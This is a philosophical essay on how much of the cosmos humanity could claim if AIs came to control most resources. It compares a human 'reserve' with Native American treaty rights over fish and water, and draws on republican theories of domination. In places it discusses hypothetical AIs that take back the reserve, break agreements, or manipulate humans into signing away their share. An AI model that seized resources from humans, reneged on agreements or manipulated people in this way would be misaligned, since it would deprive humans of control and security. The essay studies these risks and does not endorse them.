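Bostrom's "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) lists permanent stagnation as one of four classes of existential risk, alongside human extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation has close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly attain. Stagnation can follow a collapse, but progress could also level off permanently at a standard somewhat above today's. The comfortable reserve looks much like this second case. It fits the description less well if AIs share their technology, because people would then have the knowledge of a mature civilisation and lack only the matter to use it on.

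In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) describes humanity as still in its "earliest infancy", with hundreds of millions of years ahead on Earth and perhaps trillions beyond it. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes getting locked into a bad set of futures while civilisation remains intact. He notes that mice know very little of music or art, and asks what we might be missing in the same way. The New York Review of Books quotes his hope for ways of thinking "beyond our present understanding", but calls his case for the long-term future incomplete.

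The dystopias Ord has in mind have little or no value, but a comfortable reserve would have a great deal, since it would contain about 10^17 good lives. The reserve seems disastrous only when compared with the 10^35 human lives that Bostrom and colleagues think the whole endowment could support.

But in this scenario AIs would use the rest of the endowment, and they matter morally too. Ord counts new moral agents that people create as part of humanity, and the online essay *Are existential risks just about humanity* points out that he wants to protect humanity's potential to bring about whatever is valuable, including the welfare of other beings. AIs that filled the galaxies with flourishing minds could therefore fulfill humanity's potential while humans stayed on Earth.

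The same problem affects other arguments about lost value. Forethought's *Better Futures* describes a "common-sense utopia" of about a hundred billion happy, free people, and argues that even this could fall far short of the best achievable future. But AIs might supply the missing value, so this doesn't show that humans need more room. Finneron-Burns quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit on people who think extinction would be terrible because the highest achievements in science, art and moral progress lie in future centuries. AIs could make those achievements too, and even a reserve the size of a galaxy would not stop them from getting there first.

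The claim that humans are owed more room therefore needs an argument that a small reserve is bad for humans themselves, not just that it would leave the universe with less of value.

### What humans would lose

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a small reserve would have too little matter for anyone there to grow to the level of the strongest AIs, even if AIs looked after people as well as physics allows. According to the essay, humanity's chance of getting a larger share lies in the transitional period before AIs have an overwhelming advantage.

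However, the essay also mentions a limit on the AIs' size. Only so much matter can be gathered around one star, and signals would take years to cross a mind spread over several stars. If the strongest AIs are about the size of one star system, a human would need roughly one star to match them. The solar system has room for only one such mind, but the Milky Way has room for about 250 billion, so eight billion people could each have a star and use only about 3 percent of the galaxy.

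The complaint that humans could never catch up is therefore strong if the reserve is one planet or star, but much weaker if it is one galaxy. It becomes somewhat stronger again if minds that think more slowly can be larger. A mind that took a million years over each thought could span the Milky Way, and AIs would have room for far more minds of that size than humans would.

A small reserve could also let people's abilities decay. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that removes everyone's ability to reason, and mentions that dependence on technology might similarly rob us of our intelligence. She thinks humanity would not survive in such cases, even though humans would. Frick describes a case in which each generation starts from scratch, with no knowledge that earlier ones existed, and he says much of what we mean by humanity would be lost. So the claim to persist plausibly requires people to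 keep learning and passing on what they learn, which they could do on Earth.

### Why a fixed reserve might be enough

In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't*, Ord mentions how long we could last, how much of the cosmos we could explore, how good our lives could be and what we could achieve. Only some of this requires owning more of the cosmos. Exploration mainly requires fuel and permission to travel. Getting a 1,000-tonne ship to a tenth of the speed of light takes about 4.5 × 10^20 joules, which is nine months of humanity's present energy use but only about a millionth of a second of the Sun's output.

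Many improvements to people's lives would also fit near Earth. *Stratified Utopia* describes a future arranged in layers around Earth. In one of the inner layers, people live for centuries; in the next, they also have material abundance; and a little further out, they can redesign their bodies or replace them with machines.

Even large increases in mental ability might not need another star. If people used one percent of Earth's sunlight to run machines that extended their minds, each of eight billion people would have about 210,000 watts, as much as 10,000 human brains use. Some people might want to transfer their minds from brains to computers, becoming uploads. If each upload could run on 20 watts, as a brain does, eight billion of them would need less than one percent of the power humanity uses now.

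A larger mind would use up a fixed reserve sooner. If each of eight billion people used a million times today's average power, the solar system's hydrogen would last about 10^18 years. That is a millionth as long as it would last at today's rate, but still some 70 million times the present age of the universe.

People who want to outrank the AIs, or just keep up with them, might never be satisfied. *Stratified Utopia* notes that when two parties compete for status by acquiring more, both can use up a lot of resources without changing their relative rank. Giving humans more stars to help them keep up would achieve little if the AIs responded by growing further.

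It is also unclear whom a small reserve would wrong, because of Parfit's non-identity problem. A policy that changes how people live also changes who meets whom and which children they have. After a few generations on a comfortable reserve, no one alive would have been born if humanity had expanded. If their lives are good, they can hardly complain that the policy made them worse off.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Someone born on the reserve five hundred years from now may owe her existence to the policy, but the AIs would keep refusing her a longer life or a way out after she was born. Changing the policy after her birth would benefit her without affecting whether she exists. People alive when the agreement was made could also complain, particularly if they could have lived for thousands of years.

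The argument does succeed against the idea that humanity is wronged simply because it never becomes as large as it could have been. Ord's comparison with infancy may obscure this. Stunting a child's growth harms someone who would otherwise have become a healthy adult, but a species has no normal adult size, so humanity would not be stunted if it never owned a second galaxy.

Growth also takes resources from other minds. A person who grew to use the entire output of a star would use power that could run about 10^25 digital minds. She might be so much happier or wiser than those minds would be that this was a good use of the star, but then she would be a super-beneficiary herself. Her claim to the star would rest on what she could do with it, and an AI could make the same claim.

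### A worthy successor

Some people would welcome humanity giving way to something better. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* profiles Dan Faggella, founder of the research firm Emerj, who hopes advanced AI will produce a "worthy successor". He means a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. His podcast, The Trajectory, has a series on which intelligences would deserve that role.

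This standard is demanding, and power alone would not meet it. It also concerns who should steer the future, so one could accept it and still leave humans a secure home. It mainly challenges the idea that humans should have enough room to keep up with the AIs, since a wiser mind could presumably do more with the same stars.

A claim to unlimited development is harder to defend against a wiser mind than a claim to persist is. Refusing to give up your home to someone who would use it better is different from demanding their land so that you can become as capable as they are.

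Joe Carlsmith suggests on the podcast that the worthy successor could be a wiser civilisation rather than a single entity. He sees AI more as a set of tools that might help people think more clearly and become better philosophers than as a replacement for humanity. That kind of growth depends much more on time and good teachers than on a large share of cosmic resources.

Forethought makes a case for handing decisions to AIs that would revise their values through careful philosophy, because a future locked into something like present human values would probably miss almost all possible value. It considers a deal in which current values govern nearby space and distant space goes to whatever turns out to be most valuable. But humans on the nearby reserve could do philosophy too. They would have little reason to want the distant galaxies for themselves if they came to agree with the AIs, but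 they might badly want somewhere to act on their own conclusions if they didn't.

In the online debate *Alignment and succession*, one side holds that people and their lineage may go on living and keep power even if something else would be "more optimal". A critic replies that AIs would then also be allowed to pursue their own desires and take over the universe. A rule that lets every kind of being keep what it needs to live avoids this objection because it can apply to humans and AIs alike. A rule that allows unlimited growth can't, since humans and AIs can't both have the whole cosmos.

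### Do people who change themselves keep the claim?

In the passage that *Superintelligence odds and ends II* quotes, Bostrom's Milky Way preserve would give humans room to live as they are and the chance to develop into "beatific posthuman spirits". That chance would be worth little if they lost the galaxy as soon as they stopped being human.

In "Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up", Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. The central capacities are staying healthy and active, thinking, and enjoying life with appropriate emotions. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, but not that all would be. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, questions the argument that we should become posthuman because it would be better for us. People can share Vaccari's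 doubts and still think adults should be free to make the change.

Whether people who become posthuman would keep their claim depends on what it rests on. If the claim protects particular people, they keep it as long as they remain the same people, just as a lender who gets a brain implant is still owed her money. Bostrom thinks someone could become posthuman and remain the same person if the change was gradual, she freely chose each step, and she kept most of her abilities, her memories and many of her relationships. Someone whom a machine rebuilt overnight, with none of her memories, would have a much weaker case.

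If humanity's claim rests on its value as something to cherish, a radical change could destroy what the reserve was meant to protect. Finneron-Burns's definition, which requires human bodies, would exclude uploads. But she presumes that most scholars of existential risk would not mind if our species evolved naturally into another with greater abilities. That weakens the case for treating the present human body as essential and supports a narrower objection to sudden replacement.

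If the claim is to an equal share of common resources, a person keeps it however much she changes. An AI with moral standing would have the same right to a share, so she could not lose hers by becoming more like an AI.

An essay in the magazine Berfrois proposes a "Shakespeare test", under which a future civilisation is still continuous with ours if its life reflects aspects of Shakespeare's work and it can still appreciate the plays. The test gives some evidence of whether a culture has survived, but it is a poor way to decide who gets resources. Many people alive today have never read Shakespeare, and an AI trained on human literature might appreciate the plays better than most humans do, but that would not entitle it to part of the human reserve.

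A rule based on descent would be easier to apply. Each person could keep her share through any changes she made to herself and pass it to her successors without it growing. If she merged with an AI, the combined mind would have her share of the reserve and whatever the AI already owned. This would stop AIs from claiming human resources just by absorbing a person, and nobody would have to decide whether the result was still human. People who wanted a homeland for unmodified humans could still set aside part of the reserve for one.

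### A right to enhancement

Of the ways to allow development, letting people improve themselves within their reserve takes the fewest resources. It requires no more matter from the AIs, and they could share their technology using almost no resources, because copying a design does not use it up. A right to enhancement could mean only that AIs may not interfere, or that they must also help. The difference is large, since humans working alone might take centuries to develop treatments that AIs could hand over in a day.

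The AIs would give up some security by letting humanity develop. One star could support a very capable mind, which might be dangerous even to beings that owned all the other stars. The AIs could reasonably ask for inspections, or for limits on weapons and on creating minds that suffer, but a ban on making people healthier or wiser would be much harder to justify.

Other humans might be harmed more. If a few people became far more capable than their neighbours, they could end up running the reserve. Equal access to enhancement would reduce this risk, but it would not satisfy people who wanted to stay as they were.

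### An option to expand

People could also accept a small reserve now in return for the right to claim more later. This would suit them well, because nobody today can judge how much room a far more capable person would want.

Suppose humans received the solar system and an option to claim the rest of the Milky Way within the next million years. In that time, a star like the Sun burns about one part in 70,000 of its hydrogen. If humans never used the option, the AIs would get the galaxy a million years late, but with nearly all of its fuel left. Options on distant galaxies would waste more if nobody sent probes in the meantime. At the rate of loss to cosmic expansion that Ord gives, a million-year delay would put 0.02 percent of those galaxies out of reach.

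AIs could avoid most of the waste by using the starlight until humans wanted it. But they might fill the galaxy with minds that had nowhere else to go, and Waldron's argument about the waterholes implies that humans might then have to let those minds stay. The agreement should therefore allow only temporary uses that the AIs could move elsewhere.

The conditions for using the option matter as much as its size. If humans could claim the galaxy on the first day, they would in effect already own it. If the option never expired, the AIs could never safely build anything permanent there. Letting humans expand once they were using most of their reserve would reward them for wasting energy or having more children. A better condition might be two votes a century apart, which would test whether people still wanted to expand after having time to think.

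### A right to leave

Finally, AIs could keep the reserve fixed but let anyone leave it and join their society. Someone who wanted to become a vast mind could pursue that outside the reserve, without everyone on Earth having to change too or the AIs having to set aside a galaxy for humanity.

How much AIs would give up would depend on the terms of admission. Running eight billion uploads at 20 watts each would use a negligible part of one star's output. But if a million AIs owned everything and every newcomer received an equal share, eight billion humans could join and take 99.99 percent of it. AIs would presumably offer admission and a modest allowance, and leave newcomers to earn or trade for anything more.

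Those terms might be hard on humans. A biological body cannot live on 20 watts, so an emigrant might have to become an upload, and she might have nothing to sell that AIs wanted to buy. The right to leave would be worth more if she could take her share of the reserve with her. People also need to know what is outside to decide sensibly whether to leave. The firewalls in *Stratified Utopia* might protect ordinary life near Earth, but they stop information from flowing from its more exotic outer layers to the inner ones.

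Departures could also harm those who stayed. About a third of the people of St Kilda, a remote group of Scottish islands, emigrated to Australia in 1852. The community never recovered, and in 1930 the last 36 islanders left at their own request. A reserve of ten billion people could lose many more before it was in danger, but the most curious and ambitious might be the first to go. An agreement could make leaving less risky by letting emigrants return. It would also need rules on the voting rights of anyone who returned with the power of a million minds.

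## How have American courts measured the shares reserved for Native nations?

Judges have already had to decide how much of a resource a people keeps after losing control of most of it. In the nineteenth century, Native nations gave up most of their land in treaties and other agreements, often under heavy pressure. They kept reservations and some rights outside them, but the agreements rarely stated how much fish or water the nations were entitled to. When settlers began competing for the same fish and rivers, courts had to work out what the nations had kept.

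The comparison with humans and AIs is limited. These rights belong to living nations that governed themselves and used these resources long before the United States existed, and many of their losses were wrongs that one group of humans did to another. Their loss of control was not due to lesser ability. In the 1850s, Native people in western Washington caught most of the fish that settlers ate. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Washington v. Washington State Commercial Passenger Fishing Vessel Association* (1979), attributed the later decline of their fisheries largely to illegal regulation and exclusion. The cases are useful here only for showing how different measures of a share work when populations, technology or the resource itself changes.

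### Half the salmon or a moderate living

In 1854 and 1855, Isaac Stevens, the governor of Washington Territory, negotiated treaties with the region's tribes. The tribes gave up millions of acres for $207,500, some small reservations and several guarantees, including the right to take fish at their usual places "in common with all citizens of the Territory". The interpreter explained this in Chinook Jargon, a trading language of about 300 words. Native people made up three quarters of the area's roughly 10,000 inhabitants, salmon were abundant, and neither side planned for a shortage.

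Large-scale canning began in the 1890s, and non-Native fishermen came to take most of the catch. By 1974, the tribes were taking about 2 percent of the salmon and trout in the treaty area.

The parties to the resulting lawsuit proposed four readings of the treaties. The tribes claimed as many fish as they needed for food and trade. The federal government, which sued on their behalf, proposed half the catch or what the tribes needed, whichever was less. Washington's fisheries department eventually offered a third of the catch. Its game department argued that the tribes had a right to access their fishing places and to fish without licence fees, but no right to any particular share.

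In *United States v. Washington* (1974), Judge George Boldt of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington read the treaty phrase "in common with" to mean "sharing equally". The tribes could take up to half of the harvestable fish, which were those not needed upstream for spawning. Fish that tribal members caught on their reservations, or for ceremonies and their own meals, did not count towards the half.

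The Supreme Court upheld most of this in 1979 but decided that those fish did count. It also stressed that half was a maximum, not a guaranteed minimum. The treaties secured "so much as, but no more than, is necessary" to give the tribes a livelihood, which the Court described as a moderate living. If a tribe dwindled to a few members or found other ways to support itself, a judge could reduce its share.

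The tribe therefore gets either a fraction of the harvestable fish or enough for a moderate living, whichever is smaller. Suppose a run has a million harvestable fish and a tribe needs 300,000 of them for a moderate living.

| Situation | Half the run | Needed for a moderate living | Tribe's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 500,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| The tribe doubles in size | 500,000 | 600,000 | 500,000 |
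| The tribe shrinks to a tenth | 500,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| The run shrinks by half | 250,000 | 300,000 | 250,000 |

A growing tribe gets more fish until its share reaches half the run, and after that its members have to split that half. This is more generous than Barry's rule that each generation must bear the consequences of its own growth.

Under this test, a judge can cut the tribes' half if they can live on less, but nobody asks whether the other fishermen need theirs. The Court justified capping the tribes' share on the grounds that the treaties gave both sides a right to fish, so the tribes' needs should not use up the whole resource. That explains why the tribes cannot have everything, but not why the other side should get all of the surplus.

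If AIs and humans adopted the same rule for the cosmos, the ceiling of half the endowment would never matter, because people need far less than that. An agreement that seemed to offer humans up to half of everything would in practice give them only enough to live comfortably.

The Court's rejection of "equal opportunity" is more encouraging for humans. Washington State argued that each tribal member had the same chance to catch fish as anyone else. About 800 Native people then fished for a living in the state, compared with more than 6,600 other commercial fishermen and 280,000 licensed sport fishermen. The Court said that an equal chance against so many people, with more money and better equipment, would probably leave the tribes virtually no catch. It held that the treaties gave a share to the tribes as groups, so other fishermen could not shrink that share by growing in number. Humans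 would need the same protection against digital minds that can copy themselves.

A share of a salmon run is also worth little if the salmon disappear. The Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Washington* summarises a 1980 district court ruling that hatchery fish count towards the tribes' share, and that the treaties imply some protection for the rivers where the fish live. An appeals court set aside the broad ruling on habitat in 1985. But in 2018 an equally divided Supreme Court left in place an order for Washington to replace road culverts that blocked salmon from swimming upstream.

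### Water for a purpose

The water cases began with an 1888 agreement in which the Gros Ventre and Assiniboine tribes gave up most of a large territory in Montana and kept the Fort Belknap reservation, bordered by the Milk River. The agreement did not mention water. Settlers then built dams upstream. The federal government sued them, and in *Winters v. United States* (1908) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the tribes.

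The settlers argued that the land the tribes had given up was as dry as the land they had kept, so the government could hardly have meant settlers to farm it without the river. They added that thousands of people now lived in the area and that losing the water would break up their communities. The Court accepted that the agreement could support either side's inference. It chose the one that served the purpose of the reservation, because its land would be almost worthless without irrigation and because courts resolve ambiguities in such agreements from the tribes' point of view.

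Under the Winters rule, an agreement to leave Earth to humans would not have to list everything the planet needs from outside, since a promise of a habitable planet would include whatever keeps it habitable. Resolving doubts in favour of humans would also make sense if AIs, with their greater knowledge, had drafted the terms.

Winters rights also last when nobody uses them. In much of the American West, the first person to use the water has priority in a shortage, and in Arizona an ordinary user who stops for five years can lose the right. A tribe's right dates from the creation of its reservation. Others may use the water in the meantime, but the tribe can claim it later, even from people who have relied on it for decades. A human option to expand would need a similar rule.

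A reserved right to water does not oblige anyone to deliver it. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Navajo Nation's 1868 treaty did not require the federal government to take active steps to secure water for it. Humans could similarly own a distant star but be unable to use it because AIs had no duty to help them reach it.

### Counting acres instead of people

*Winters* established that a reservation comes with enough water for its purpose, but courts still had to decide how much that was. In 1963, the U.S. Supreme Court did so for five reservations along the lower Colorado River in *Arizona v. California*. Arizona wanted to give the tribes only what they could reasonably be expected to need, which in practice meant counting people. The Court refused because it could only guess at future populations and their needs. It awarded enough water to irrigate all the "practicably irrigable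 acreage", meaning the reservation land that farmers could irrigate at a reasonable cost.

The five reservations got rights to about 900,000 acre-feet of water a year. An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep. The award was meant to cover present and future needs, but it would not rise with their populations. A 1979 U.S. Supreme Court decree allowed adjustments once the reservations' boundaries were settled, so a reservation that gained land could get more water. But in 1983 the Court refused to add water for irrigable land that the government had left out of its original claim, because it wanted the earlier decision to be final.

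This measure uses what the land can support as a stand-in for what its people may someday need, rather than setting a fraction of the river or a threshold for each person. A small population can receive a generous share, and nobody has an incentive to have more children to obtain more water. But the people bear the risk that their population will outgrow what the land can support.

If AIs measured Earth's energy in this way, they would ask how much people could use without overheating the planet, regardless of how many lived there at the time. That amount would be well above humanity's present use but far below the output of a star.

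### A homeland that can change

In its 2001 Gila River decision, *In re the General Adjudication of All Rights to Use Water*, the Arizona Supreme Court rejected irrigable acreage as the only measure, partly because it favours tribes on flat land near rivers. Courts had denied reserved water to the Mescalero Apache, in the mountains of New Mexico, because they could not show that irrigation there would pay. The measure also gives tribes a reason to invent unrealistic irrigation schemes, since they have to present themselves as farmers to get water, and it can award more water than a reservation needs.

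The court held that a reservation's purpose is to be a "permanent home and abiding place", a phrase from *Winters*. It noted that more than 40 percent of Americans lived and worked on farms in 1880, but fewer than 5 percent did by 2001. It reasoned that tribes should be as free as other Americans had been to change how they lived and used water. The court quoted a Wyoming judge who wrote that a homeland "will not be a static place frozen in an instant of time".

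Under this standard, a judge looks at a tribe's history and culture, its land and natural resources, its economy, its past use of water, and its present and projected population. Population cannot be the only factor, but the court thought it had to be considered because people always need water. Proposed projects also have to be practical and economically sound.

This standard suits a people whose needs will change in ways nobody can foresee. It would count against a reserve that was comfortable but never let people change how they live. It would not support unlimited growth, because the court still limited each tribe to the minimum its homeland requires. It is unclear how much development that minimum includes. A tribe that wants to open a factory can point to other communities that have one. Humans who wanted minds the size of a star could point only to the AIs, because no comparable human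 community would have them.

The court contrasted tribal homelands with other land the federal government sets aside. At Devil's Hole, part of Death Valley National Monument, a rare desert fish lives in an underground pool. In 1976 the U.S. Supreme Court protected that pool from nearby pumping, but only as far as preserving the monument required. Basing humanity's claim on the value of the species might similarly justify only enough resources to sustain a population. Treating humanity as a people with a home leads to a larger share, because its residents have some say in what the home is for.

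The homeland standard's drawback is that it gives no number in advance. The Arizona court admitted it would have preferred a simple rule, and expected the process to be difficult and slow. The Gila River Indian Community eventually settled, and Congress approved about 653,500 acre-feet of water a year for it in 2004. Humans would have to think carefully before accepting such a flexible standard from AIs, because whoever judged what a homeland needs could make the share almost as small as they liked.

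### When Congress broke a treaty

All these measures assume that the stronger party will keep the agreement. The Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867 gave the Kiowa and Comanche a reservation in what became Oklahoma, and the Apache later joined them. Under the treaty, nobody could take any of the land they held in common unless three quarters of the adult men signed an agreement.

In 1892, federal commissioners collected 456 signatures for an agreement to break up the reservation. A government agent certified that there were 562 adult men, which would have made the signatures enough. Later records showed 639 men aged 21 or over, leaving the agreement 23 signatures short. The tribes also said that interpreters had misled them, including about the price of the land. Congress changed the terms without asking the tribes again, enacted the agreement in 1900, and opened about two million acres to settlers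 the next year.

Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued to stop this. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him without deciding whether there had been fraud or too few signatures. It held that Congress could break a treaty with a tribe on its own authority, and that courts had to presume Congress acted in good faith and could not examine its motives. The Court called the loss of the land "a mere change in the form of investment" and said that anyone harmed should appeal to Congress.

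The Court based this power on the tribes' supposed dependence on the government, quoting an earlier decision that attributed their weakness largely to the government's own treatment of them. By that reasoning, a government can weaken a people and then cite their weakness as a reason to control their property. Humans should be wary of any agreement that would give AIs a guardian's power over humanity's reserve, however kind the AIs seem at the time.

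The ruling has never been overturned, but according to EBSCO's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*, later decisions place constitutional limits on Congress, particularly concerning property and due process. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the Sioux compensation for the Black Hills, which Congress had taken in 1877 despite a treaty with the same three-quarters rule. The award was more than $100 million with interest, but the Sioux have refused it because they want the land back, which illustrates why an amount of money may not replace a particular place. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Court held that the Creek reservation still existed because Congress had never clearly abolished it. Congress can therefore still break its promises, but it has to do so openly and may have to pay compensation.

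Tribes have had more success against states and settlers than against the federal government, partly because the federal government has sometimes taken their side. When Washington State officials resisted Boldt's ruling, the district court supervised the fisheries directly and could call on federal law enforcement. Lone Wolf had no such help because he was suing to stop the federal government itself. AIs that controlled almost everything would be in Congress's position, with no stronger government to make them keep their word.

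## Can humanity be free on a reserve that AIs could take back?

Even if the AIs kept their word and nobody touched humanity's reserve for a billion years, people there could speak, build and marry as they pleased only because the AIs let them. One tradition in political philosophy holds that such people would not be free, however well they lived.

### The slave of a kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has done more than anyone to revive this tradition, which goes back to republican Rome. A slave with a very kind master might never be given an order, and might get up when he likes and work at what he likes. The Romans still thought he was the opposite of a free person, because everything he did depended on someone else's will. If freedom only means that nobody interferes with you, he is as free as his master.

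Pettit (2026) holds in *Domination and Subordination* that a person is dominated in a choice when someone else has the power to interfere in it more or less at will. Interfering includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or lying about it. Employees whose employer could fire them for their political opinions speak only with the employer's permission, even if the employer lets them say what they like at election time.

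Interference does not always make someone unfree. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), Simpson gives the example of handing a friend the key to your drinks cabinet and making her promise to return it only a day after you ask. She interferes with you by making you wait, but she does not dominate you, because you set the terms. She would dominate you if she kept the key for your own good without your agreement.

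Pettit requires only enough protection in the choices that matter most, such as where to live and whom to associate with, for people to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He calls this the eyeball test. People can fail it without knowing, since someone who learns only later that another person had power over those choices was unfree all along. Children on the reserve who had never heard of the AIs would still be living under domination.

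### Well-kept humans as pets

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's account to explain what would be wrong with that.

Sparrow starts from what people who worry about superintelligence generally assume, that it could outwit any human attempt to restrain it. It could therefore interfere in our choices whenever it wanted to. A friendly superintelligence would not want to, but it would still have the power. Everything humans did would depend on its wishes, which is what domination means. Sparrow concludes that making AI friendly would not preserve our freedom, and that we have strong reason to stop research that might lead to superintelligence.

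He considers several ways to avoid this problem. The AI might interfere only when this served our interests, but it would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. It might instead consult us and carry out our wishes, much as democratic governments do. But citizens can ultimately overthrow those governments, and we could not overthrow the AI if it stopped listening to us.

The hardest case is an AI that is certain never to want to harm us, which Sparrow admits pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He thinks we would still be unfree as long as the AI could harm us if it ever wanted to, and would be free only if its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and warns that an AI with permanently fixed motives might keep a mistaken idea of what is good for us.

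People on a reserve would be better off than pets in one respect, because they would have their own laws and property. But no power stronger than the AIs would enforce those rights, just as none stopped Congress from breaking its treaties with Native American nations. Humanity would keep Earth only as long as the AIs were willing to respect its title.

### Could domination be for the best?

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us but denies that this would necessarily be bad. Luck argues that an all-powerful, perfectly good God could also interfere with us at will, and nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal, so anyone who finds Sparrow's argument convincing should hope that God does not exist. Luck thinks people who reject that conclusion should question whether we ought to want as much freedom as possible.

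Luck then describes two futures. In both, a friendly AI gives humanity marvellous technology, and people become decadent and decide to protect their luxury by attacking every alien civilisation that might one day rival them. In one future the AI cannot act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against those interests, and it stops them. The second future is plainly better, even though the AI dominates us in it. Luck argues that we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as we can have while a well-motivated AI can still step in when that is right. Parents have a similar power over their children, and taking it away entirely would do more harm than good.

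The example does show that humans should be under some restraint. If people on the reserve began creating billions of digital minds to torture them, somebody ought to be able to stop it. But a power to prevent torture is much narrower than a power to take back Earth, and the example supports only the narrower one. It also doesn't show that the AIs should hold that power without answering to anyone. If we cannot trust humans to judge their own case, a court that neither side controls could decide when the AIs may intervene.

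The comparison with parents has similar limits, some of which Luck acknowledges. Children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not. They also grow up, and in most countries a court can remove them from abusive parents, whereas humans on a reserve might never outgrow their dependence and would have no court to turn to. Luck claims only that domination by the right kind of agent might be acceptable, and is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be that kind of agent.

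### Is anyone free from domination?

Another reply to Sparrow is that humans already dominate one another, so nobody has the freedom from domination that AIs would be taking away. Simpson imagines a slave with three kind masters. No single master is strong enough to force him to do anything, but any two together are. The slave does what he wants only because they have not decided to join forces against him, so if one kind master dominates his slave, these three do as well.

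Nearly everyone is in that slave's position. Simpson describes a young Dalit, a member of the group that the Indian caste system treats as untouchable, who draws water from a well that higher castes also use. Mobs have killed Dalits for this within living memory. Even if every villager has now come to reject caste, they could still attack him together, and only their convictions prevent it. Pettit does not count a master's good intentions as protection, so he cannot count the villagers' either.

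A state can protect a man from his neighbours, but then he needs protection from the state. Pettit answers that the people as a whole keep the state in check because they are ready to resist it. Simpson replies that people who can act together to defeat a government can also act together to crush any individual. Nobody, including kings and generals, could then be free in Pettit's sense.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, answer that a group that might form does not yet have power. Suppose a woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two of her neighbours could overpower her. Two who wanted to attack her could do it only if each knew the other was willing and they had a plan for meeting. Strangers in a healthy society do not know who else would be willing, and anyone who tried to find out would risk exposure. By contrast, if the white customers in a café in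 the early twentieth-century American South all knew that the others would help throw out a Black customer, they had power over him even while they left him alone.

This answer works well for joggers but much less well for humans on a reserve. AIs might be able to learn one another's intentions and agree on a plan within seconds, and an AI with a billion stars would not need a partner. Humans who fear one coalition can usually join another, but people on the reserve might have nothing to offer any coalition strong enough to protect them.

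The jogger's case suggests how a very weak party could be safe. She is safe because her potential attackers cannot count on each other, even though she is no stronger than they would be. If there were many independent AIs, and most of them would turn against any AI that proposed seizing the reserve, an AI that wanted it would be like a mugger who dares not look for an accomplice. Lovett and Pettit note that republicans disagree about whether people must control a threatening power themselves or whether allies and laws can do it for them. If allies and laws are enough, humans could be free without any strength of their own as long as the AIs stayed divided, though humans could do little to keep them divided.

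In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, the philosopher Niko Kolodny (2025) calls worries about domination an unstable mixture of two concerns, one about being safe from invasion and one about social hierarchy. Hierarchy would remain a problem even on a perfectly safe reserve. If we consider only safety, the AIs' good intentions help because they make an invasion less likely.

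But a settlement meant to last billions of years needs the AIs' intentions to be extremely reliable. If the AIs had a one in a million chance each year of changing their minds, they would have a 63 percent chance of doing so within a million years. Someone who cares only about the probability of interference therefore has almost as much reason as Pettit to want a check on the AIs' power.

### Would a larger reserve help?

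Unlike the resources people need to live well, the resources they need to resist seizure depend on how much the attacker has. If humanity's reserve and the AIs' territory both became a thousand times larger, people could live more lavishly, but they would be no harder to conquer.

How much they would need depends on how much easier it is to defend territory than to take it. Suppose defenders can hold out against an attacker with D times their resources. Humans could then resist everyone else combined if their share of the total was at least

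1 / (1 + D).

If defence has no advantage, D is 1 and humans need half of all resources. If D is 10,000, they need about 0.01 percent. If D is 10^20, one star can hold out against an endowment of 10^20 Suns.

Even if D were 10,000, a huge advantage, resistance would take about 5 × 10^28 times the resources everyone would need to live at four times today's average energy use. If resistance can work at all, security is therefore by far the strongest reason for humans to want more than a star or two.

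Nobody knows what D would be. Forethought says that if defence is dominant in space, each star or galaxy could govern itself without much fear of its neighbours, but it does not claim that defence will be dominant. Distance helps the defender, since the AIs could not quickly use the power of remote galaxies against Earth. But if humans held only the solar system, the AIs could still have some 17 million stars within 1,000 light-years. If humans held the whole Milky Way, the nearest large galaxy the AIs could hold would be 2.5 million light-years away.

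Humans could not run a reserve the size of the Milky Way by themselves. The galaxy has about 31 stars for every person now alive, so people would need AIs to guard nearly all of them, and those AIs could take the galaxy from the inside. A reserve small enough for people to look after themselves might leave them less dependent on AIs, but it might also be easier to conquer.

More territory would also not protect humanity against persuasion. AIs that understood people far better than people understand themselves might persuade them to sign the reserve away, and a larger reserve would give the AIs more reason to try. Taking Earth's sunlight would add almost nothing to what the AIs already had, whereas 0.01 percent of the endowment might be worth scheming to get.

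Humans might not have to win a war to keep their reserve if they could make seizing it pointless, for example by destroying whatever the AIs hoped to gain. Forethought discusses an extreme version of this, vacuum decay, a change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. It cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that vacuum decay can be triggered deliberately. If it can, and one star system is enough to do it, even a tiny reserve could threaten everyone. That would give humans a deterrent, but using it would kill them too, and the AIs would have an overwhelming reason to monitor or disarm the reserve.

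Cosmic expansion will isolate our Local Group of galaxies in about 150 billion years. After that, humans who held all of it would be safe from everyone outside, whatever the AIs wanted. Until then, humans would need some other protection.

### AIs built to keep the agreement

If humans cannot match the AIs' power, they could try to influence what the AIs want, provided they start while humans still build them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority live very good lives and are motivated to uphold the arrangement, including when they design the next generation. Any AI that wanted to take the reserve would then be far outnumbered.

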